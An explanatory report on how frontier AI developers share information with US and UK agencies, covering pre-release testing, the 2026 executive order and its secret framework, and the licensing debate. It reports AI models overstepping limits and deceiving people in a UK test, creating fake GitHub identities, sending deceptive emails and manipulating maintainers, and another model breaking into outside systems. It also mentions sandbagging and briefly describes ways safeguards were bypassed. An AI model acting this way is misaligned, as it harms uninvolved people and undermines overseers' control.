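# Information sharing between AI developers and government agencies, and the privacy and competition questions it raises

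## What developers know, what agencies know, and who passes it on

Companies that build the most capable AI systems tell government agencies what those systems can do, how they fail and who misuses them, and agencies tell the companies about threats. Companies do some of this voluntarily, and the law requires some of it. Information sharing also involves records about ordinary people. Chatbot companies give some of these records to the authorities, and agencies link others across their own databases. Both kinds of sharing raise questions about privacy and about which companies benefit.

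### What a developer can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under this definition, a leading model can drop out of the category as other models improve, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

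Developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model is not a developer in this sense, and it sees the model mostly from the outside, as the public does.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block what the training misses. These safeguards do not remove the model's abilities, so a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station's computers may still be able to explain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have bypassed safeguards by putting a forbidden request in the past tense, or in a language that was rare in the training data. The public product is therefore a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. The developer can judge this much better because it can run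 the model with the safeguards off.

The developer also knows what data went into the model, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, Bengio and colleagues note, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Developers also keep logs of what customers type and how the model responds, and from these a company may notice, for example, that a criminal group has opened a dozen accounts. They also know about security breaches, such as an attempt to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. Outsiders usually learn of these breaches when the company chooses to disclose them.

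Outsiders cannot easily close the knowledge gap by building their own copy of a model to study, because training a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard is useful mainly to people who want to defeat it. But developers can also use secrecy to hide bad practices, such as training on unlicensed material, and they have an interest in keeping quiet about embarrassing accidents. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use or offer less restricted versions to selected customers, which would make tests of the public product less and less informative.

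Developers also lack a full view of their models, so an agency that obtained every document a developer holds would still be missing a good deal of information. Developers often cannot predict which abilities training will produce, and they cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer. In experiments, some models have performed worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging.

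### What agencies hold

Agencies also have information and experience that developers lack. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has set out what the US government could contribute: intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups, long experience of running facilities at different levels of security, and classified datasets for judging whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

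Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of agencies knowing what developers don't. A developer can ask its model questions about bomb design, but much of the knowledge needed to check the answers is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has that knowledge and evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

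When someone steals a model, the developer sees strange logins on its own network. An intelligence agency may know which foreign service is behind them and how the same people got into other companies. Neither side's information is much use alone, but the agency's may be too sensitive to share because it would reveal a source or a method of collection. CSET suggests that agencies can at least pass on good security practice in such cases. That is useful, but it doesn't help a company identify a current intruder.

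The government paid to develop some earlier technologies, so it could see how they were being built. It mostly did not pay for frontier AI, and has had to set up channels for sharing information with developers afterwards. The White House has pushed for more of these channels. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries.

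### Information about models and information about people

Public debate often conflates two kinds of information. The first is information about models, which covers what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and whether anyone has stolen it. It flows mainly from developers to agencies. In a routine test before launch, for example, the developer gives government testers a new model, and they try to make it write code that would break into a server. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from NIST, the US standards institute that houses the government's testers. Such tests don't require developers to share any customer's name.

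Information about people flows from companies to agencies and from one agency to another. A man applying for food assistance might write down his address, his income and the names of everyone in his household, and a year later an immigration agency might search those records to find his brother. The information was accurate and the first agency held it lawfully, but it is now being used for a purpose that wasn't stated on the form. The immigration agency could do this with a good database and no frontier AI. In other cases the source is an AI company, as when a chatbot provider gives a user's conversations to the police.

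Sharing information about models raises different objections from sharing information about people. Companies worry about protecting their trade secrets, and rivals suspect that someone else is getting favourable treatment, while people whose personal information is shared worry about their privacy. A government could learn far more about what models can do without reading any private conversations, and a strict privacy law would not affect most model testing.

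In usage records, information about a model's misuse is also information about particular people. If a developer warns an agency that hackers are using its model, the useful part of the warning is likely to be account details, network addresses and the text the hackers typed. Some of the people identified may turn out to be security researchers or students rather than hackers.

### The bodies involved

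In the United States, the main recipient of information about models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department changed its name and priorities in 2025, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy. The name changed again in 2026, and NIST's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though it still lists work under the older abbreviation. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that the public had not seen.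 An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Still, CAISI is tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. At that point it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had begun informally directing its staff. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please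 the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. When CAISI does not publish, what developers tell it stays within the government.

Two security agencies are important on the government side. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their own networks. In 2021, CISA announced the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a forum for exchanging threat information with companies, and has since used it for exercises about attacks involving AI.

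Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch, which is about the best evidence that early access does some good. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and, unlike the other two, has legal powers to demand information. Some American states have acted on their own. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers, and New York has given a similar job to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

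Companies also exchange safety information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six of its members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum would like to extend the exchange to governments.

Data-integration firms are involved in sharing information about people. They supply software and engineers to join records from separate databases, so that an agency can search and analyse them together. Palantir, an American company with many government customers, is the best-known example. It does not develop frontier models.

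### Sharing, reporting, evaluation, audit and monitoring

People use these five words loosely, so an example helps distinguish their meanings. Suppose a developer finds, a few weeks before a planned launch, that its new model can break into computer networks without human help.

The developer found this out through an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves at one point in time. Its engineers might have built a copy of a company network, told the model to reach a protected file and counted how often it succeeded. CAISI could run its own version of the test. Sharing the results of an evaluation is a separate step from running it. Testers with little time or restricted access miss things, so failing to find a danger is weak evidence that the danger is absent.

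If the developer now calls CAISI or the NSA and describes the result, it is sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum defines sharing as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, and gives a nearly identical example of a company briefing an agency on a new capability. Agencies can share information too. The NSA, for example, might reply that a foreign group is already trying the same technique. These exchanges depend on trust, because a company that expects the call to lead to a fine or a lawsuit will say less or not call at all.

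Reporting is more formal. A company sends a one-way notice to a designated authority because an event has met set criteria, usually criteria in a law. On the Frontier Model Forum's account of incident reporting, the developer probably has nothing to report yet, because discovering an ability is not an incident. If the model escapes from the test network and gets into a hospital's computers, that is plainly an incident. The case is harder to classify if an engineer shuts the model down after it reaches the hospital's login page. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit lesser events of this sort better, because a very broad duty to report would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The argument has some merit, but it comes from an association of companies that would have to do the reporting, and a voluntary channel lets the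 company decide whether to tell anyone what happened at the hospital.

An audit examines the company as well as the model. As Brundage and colleagues define it, independent outsiders with access to confidential material check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Here the auditors would want to know what the company did once it had the result, including whether it tightened security around the weights, as it had promised in its policy, and whether managers pressed the safety team to approve the launch on schedule. A government test of the model, however thorough, would not answer those questions, though auditors may run their own evaluations as well. Audits also depend on having standards to check against, and the standards for frontier AI are still underdeveloped.

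Monitoring means repeatedly observing a model, its training or its use to inform decisions. It ought to start before the launch, since the developer's own staff may already be using the model every day. After the launch, the company would watch for customers who try to use it for hacking, and an agency might compare each new version with the last. A single test is not enough, because developers keep changing both the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. However, watching how customers use a model means keeping and examining records of what they type, even though most of them are not trying to hack anything.

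## Government access to models before release

Pre-release access lets government testers use a frontier model before its developer releases it. In the United States, this access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, because the federal agency CAISI has no legal power to demand it.

### From the agreement to the follow-up tests

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the two older partnerships as ongoing, under updated memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do but usually isn't legally binding, so a company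 could probably stop sending models. NIST attributes the new terms to instructions from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan.

Once there is an agreement, the developer has to decide which version of the model to share. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. A thorough evaluation would test such a version to find out what the model can do, and the finished product to find out how hard its safeguards are to get around.

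CAISI's staff know how to test models, but they can't be experts in every field where a model might help an attacker. Evaluators from other agencies may therefore take part, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government that CAISI convenes. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* justifies the company's own agreement by arguing that such tests need national security expertise that only institutes like CAISI and their partner agencies have. Microsoft has an interest in praising the examiners, since their involvement reassures its customers. Still, the argument is clearly right for nuclear weapons, because the government holds the information that a tester would need.

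The agreements also support testing in classified environments, because testers can't enter secret questions and reference answers on a company's ordinary servers. The secrecy makes it harder to explain problems to the developer. Engineers without a security clearance can't see the questions, so testers might have to warn them that the model did worryingly well in some area of chemistry without saying which answers were the problem.

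When the testers can speak more freely, they may give practical feedback, such as that the filters fail whenever a user splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones. The developer then changes the filters, and the testers try again. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. The company decides whether to fix the problem, launch anyway or delay, and CAISI can't stop the launch under these agreements.

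The agreements also cover joint research and assessments after release, which are useful because customers find uses for a model that nobody tried beforehand. Microsoft and CAISI plan to build shared datasets and procedures for testing the company's models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). With shared tests, they could check whether an update had made a model more dangerous.

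CAISI has counted more than 40 evaluations, so its agreements with developers are in regular use. The count is a poor measure of how much protection the evaluations provide, because it may combine quick checks with long investigations. It also leaves out how many tests took place before release, how many found something serious, and what the developers did about it.

### A government test with published results

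Outsiders can judge a government evaluation only if someone publishes the results. CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which it could test without an agreement because anyone can download them. CAISI has since stopped publishing. UK AISI has been more forthcoming about some of its tests, including one that went wrong.

In July 2026, UK AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block hacking. The models were supposed to stay within a test environment, but they took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities on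 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

The figures show that at least two leading models, given a hacking task and few restrictions, will deceive real people whom nobody asked them to target. The researchers still don't fully understand why. The figures don't establish that Mythos 5 behaves about eight times as badly as its rival. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so a single bad strategy could account for many of them, and a fair comparison would also need the number of attempts each model made. The figures also don't show how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, since customers get the models with the filters on.

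The episode also shows that testing is risky, because a model without its safeguards is more dangerous than the public product if it escapes. UK AISI is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier. Nolan relays a report of a similar problem in private testing, in which a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company's systems because an outside contractor had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Governments that ask for models without safeguards need to be at least as good at containing them as the developers are, and a small agency may not be.

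### Why Mythos changed American policy

The Trump administration at first put rapid innovation ahead of safety rules, hoping to beat China. CAISI kept testing models, but observers expected it to shift from safety towards helping the industry move faster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. The model's ability to find weaknesses in software alarmed officials and large companies.

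A model that can find unknown flaws in software creates a problem of timing. A bank can use it to find and repair a flaw in its payment system, and a criminal can use it to find the same flaw and steal money. If both get the model at the same time, the criminal may well succeed before the bank finishes, because repairing a live payment system takes longer than attacking it. If the bank gets the model a month earlier, it has a good chance of repairing the flaw first. For that to happen, someone has to know before release that the model is this capable, and has to choose who gets early access. Refusals and filters help less than one might hope, because a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief.

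After the announcement, reports emerged by 4 May that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models, possibly including government clearance before release. CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

The sequence of events alone doesn't prove that Mythos was the cause. According to Insurance Journal, the May agreements fulfilled a July 2025 pledge to work with technology companies to vet models for national security risks. But the same article also links the agreements to officials' alarm about Mythos, and 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* dates the plans for a new cybersecurity directive to after Anthropic's announcement. The order's contents also suggest that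 Mythos had an influence. Its threshold is based on a model's capabilities in cyberattack and defence, and it leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which had been just as prominent in earlier debates about testing. Mythos probably explains the speed and the focus on hacking better than it explains the existence of government testing, which was already nearly two years old.

The timing was awkward for both sides, because officials needed early access to Anthropic's models while the company was in a legal fight with another part of the administration over a Pentagon contract.

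### What the June 2026 order provides

The third section of the signed White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a secret test for deciding which models matter and a voluntary procedure for getting access to them before release. Another section sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

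The test is a classified benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring method) for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for developing it, and consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department. A model that passes a threshold, which is also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model".

The government has decent reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. If the tasks leaked, a developer could train a model on them, or train it to do badly on them, and the scores would mean little. The tasks might also reveal which kinds of attack the government fears most. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. The order partly deals with this by letting developers approach the government about models still under development, and by allowing officials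 to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency has the lead rather than a civilian body. The NSA is an obvious choice for judging whether a model is good at breaking into networks. But it also spies on foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would be useful for that, so a developer might reasonably ask what else the agency will do with its model during the test. The order makes access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The requirement on use seems to be the relevant one, but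 the order leaves its content to the framework that officials were to write.

Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These organisations get to use the model before its general release. The developer and the government choose them together to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help from covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't list any partners or explain what happens when the developer and the government disagree about one.

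The procedure is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline in early August but kept it private. Critics have since argued that the arrangement still works like a licence.

People briefed on its contents told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It apparently defines neither of these terms clearly. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part. Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the model during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right,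 the rule would address a gap, since a company can otherwise run a dangerous model internally for months before launch. It would also make repairs harder, because engineers must be able to run the model to fix faults that the testers find.

Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. It can do neither once it has published the weights for anyone to download, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. However, many of the open models that worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA even if the framework allowed it.

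### The 30-day window in practice

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 31 March 2027 and to the public on 28 April. In January it asks the government whether the model is covered, and in mid-February the NSA director decides that it is. Government testers can start work on 1 March, 30 days before the partners are due to get the model, and have until the end of the month. On 31 March the partners, a group of banks and hospitals, begin using the model to look for flaws in their own systems. The public gets it on 28 April, 58 days after the testers first got access.

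The 30 days are a maximum, so the developer could offer ten, or none. If the testers find on 24 March that the model can take over a power company's control system, the developer has a week to decide what to do, and the order does not require it to postpone the release.

The order counts the days back from the release to trusted partners, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the window only as up to 30 days before the models are released, which could mean the public launch. If the finished framework counts from the public launch, the window in this example opens on 29 March, two days before the partners get the model, leaving the government almost no time to examine it before then. The difference may just be loose wording in a news story, but outsiders can't check without the text of the framework, which the White House had still not released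 by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The length of the window was one of the main points of dispute. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI chief and still advised it, secured a shorter window of 30 days, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He also helped to keep the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

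More time lets testers try more kinds of attack and repeat tests that gave surprising results, and it gives the developer longer to fix the problems they find. Two weeks is short for both testing and repairs, particularly if moving the model into a secure facility and getting it to run there takes up some of that time. But a 90-day wait delays access for banks and hospitals as well as losing the developer sales. If a rival's model with similar abilities is already in circulation, criminals may be using that one in the meantime.

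A long window also makes it harder to test the version that will be released. Developers keep training and adjusting models until shortly before launch, so a model handed over on 31 December may differ considerably from the one on sale in April. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from a late version apply to the actual product, but there is less time to act on them, and the 30 days are more likely to delay the release because the model is nearly ready. Testing of an earlier version could run alongside the developer's own work and add little delay. A sensible compromise would be to test an early version at length and then briefly check the final one for changes. The order doesn't rule this out, and the CAISI agreements, which cover testing before and after release, could accommodate it too.

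It is less clear how much else changed between May and June. Axios reported that the cancelled version had stricter requirements. BGR found only two notable differences in the section on frontier models. The window was shorter, and the commerce secretary now stands between NIST's director and the other officials. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the tech industry and considered the rest of the order substantially the same. The shorter window was probably the most important change to pre-release access, since BGR's comparison is more specific than the news reports.

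### Britain's access and the American request to go first

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. Leading developers voluntarily give it early access to their models, as they do with CAISI. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI at about the same time as its American agreement. Bloomberg has called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US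 systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld a model, Mythos 5.1, from testers at UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. A set of US organisations was already using Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic announced that only they could do so while it worked with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

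Security concerns justify a short delay at most between giving American testers access to a model and giving it to British ones. If the model can find unknown flaws in American networks, every extra organisation that holds it before those flaws are repaired adds some risk of a leak, even when the organisation belongs to a close ally. But the delay also puts the United States at risk, because a fault that the better-funded British testers would have caught is as dangerous to an American hospital as to a British one. The two institutes could instead test at the same time under the same security rules, so that one country's tests don't use up the weeks before a launch.

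On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. The reversal removes the American objection but gives Britain no right to see the models. UK AISI still depends on the developers' goodwill, and it now has reason to worry about Washington's goodwill too. In August it was also unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner under the June order, a status that would have made Britain's early access more secure.

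### Which developers take part

Five developers have announced agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among them in May. The New York Times reported in June that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company as the only major US developer still holding out. Meta responded that it hoped to sign an agreement soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

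No public announcement of a signed agreement between Meta and CAISI appears to have followed. Meta did, however, join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others at the White House meeting on 4 August where officials presented the framework under the June order. Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta is also among the six companies that have undertaken to hire external auditors by 31 December. Meta has therefore probably accepted government review in principle, but because the framework is voluntary, it can still decide whether to hand over each new model.

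## Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing, and whom it favours

Meta and every other developer that agreed to the framework in August are free to keep a model back, but that freedom means little if the government can make a company regret doing so.

### What would count as a licence

Licensing makes it unlawful to release a model without the government's permission, whereas a developer can refuse a fully voluntary review and lose nothing. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, a builder who depends on city contracts can legally refuse the mayor's request to delay a private project, but he probably won't.

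The White House's June 2026 order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

Critics argue that the review, though voluntary, works as a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It argues that developers wait for approval because officials influence when a model comes out and who gets it first, and because refusing is risky when the government can hurt a company in other ways. Some on the right agree, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes attacking a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

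### What happened to releases in 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau administers export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and had never used this power to control access to an AI model. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the public lost access to both models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit over the review. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans presumably lost access too because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its foreign users in time.

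On 26 June the department cleared Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Export controls normally work through licences, so for 18 days Anthropic faced something close to licensing. But the controls were imposed under export law on models already on the market, so the episode is evidence about the government's other powers more than about voluntary review.

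OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better test. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch while the administration built its framework, and calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. By then, OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month. On 26 June the company began a limited preview, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned an open launch for that day.

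OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to face restrictions as strict as a limit of around 20 partners and government approval of each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI's own *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days later than planned.

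So the government delayed at least one major release and had it rolled out in stages, and the developer waited for its approval. There is no public evidence that officials made OpenAI change the model itself. The company says it spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and strengthening protections before the preview, but this seems to have been its own work.

All of this happened before the framework was finished, so it can't show how the finished version operates. Some later evidence comes from the government's list of documents that it refuses to release, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The list includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says the names come from confidential customer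 lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, so apparently developers send in the lists and officials reply with the names they have cleared. The messages continued for more than six weeks after the framework was complete. The critics are right that the government has a say in who gets a model first.

### How free developers are to refuse

The consequences of refusing are harder to establish, because no leading developer is known to have openly rejected a request since June. Most of the argument rests on incentives. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the federal government is a significant customer of many of these developers. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The newsletter article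 *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that such incentives can make a voluntary scheme mandatory in effect without a rule change.

OpenAI complied with the request but said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It had just seen Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon, and it probably agreed to delay its own main product because it expected refusal to be worse.

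The Center for American Progress goes further and accuses the administration of punishing companies that don't comply, but the evidence for that is weaker. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so retaliation is a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has shown that it was the motive for the export controls. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same.

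One reply from defenders of the arrangement is that the order gives officials no power to block a release. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the equivalent section of the cancelled May draft "conspicuously hands-off", though one of the article's writers had proposed a similar period of early access. The defenders read the order correctly, but their point is less reassuring to a company that remembers the export controls.

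Another reply is that developers want the testing because none of them wants to release a model that drains a bank's accounts, so their taking part is poor evidence of coercion. This interest explains why OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 in advance, but not the 13-day delay, which the company didn't want.

The history of CAISI's agreements also shows that companies could stay out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government can achieve its goals through such voluntary testing, without coercive authority. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed nearly two years after OpenAI and Anthropic, and none is known to have suffered for the delay. But most of that time passed before Mythos alarmed the White House. Meta is a more useful example because it was still holding out after the June order, and no penalty beyond the administration's pressure has become public.

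Although the review is legally voluntary, it is close to compulsory in practice for a closed model with unusual hacking abilities. There is little evidence that developers of less capable models wait for permission. A developer under this system is in one respect worse off than an applicant for a real licence, who can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The June order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

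### The unpublished framework

The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July 2026 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Few people outside the government have read it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the text, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds, was not classified when officials finished it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, which *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) dates to late July. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta had not seen details before the meeting of 4 August.

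At that meeting, officials told the companies they would not publish the text. The officials also planned a public event later in the month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish its AI framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Two technology policy non-profits, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the coalition. It argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules (Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*).

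On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents unless an exemption applies. It requested the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. When no records came, it sued on 1 September and asked the court for a fast timetable. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that each new model would pass through the review under rules that nobody could examine in time.

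By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed very little (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. By early November no court appeared to have ruled on the refusal. The text does not appear to have become public since.

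The government claims three exemptions for the framework itself. The first protects national security, and in its letter the government warns of "grave damage" from disclosure. This exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August an official acknowledged to Axios that the framework was unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified some of it since.

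The second exemption covers information that another law, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, keeps confidential. The third protects legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president. Protection for deliberations usually applies to drafts and advice, so it seems a poor fit for rules that officials have adopted and explained to companies. The protection for presidential communications is broader and may give the government a better argument.

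Secrecy is easier to justify for the list of trusted partners. The list could help someone who wanted to steal a powerful model find out which hospitals and banks have it, a particular risk if some of them have weak security. It could also reveal a developer's customers to its rivals, and the government has claimed the exemption for confidential business information on this ground. Neither reason applies to the general rules for choosing partners, which officials could publish without naming anyone.

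### Whom the review favours

Large developers, unlike their smaller rivals, saw a draft of the rules and could comment on it. But they also face most of the delay from the review, since they build nearly all the models the framework covers. Whether the review helps them overall depends on which competitors they are compared with.

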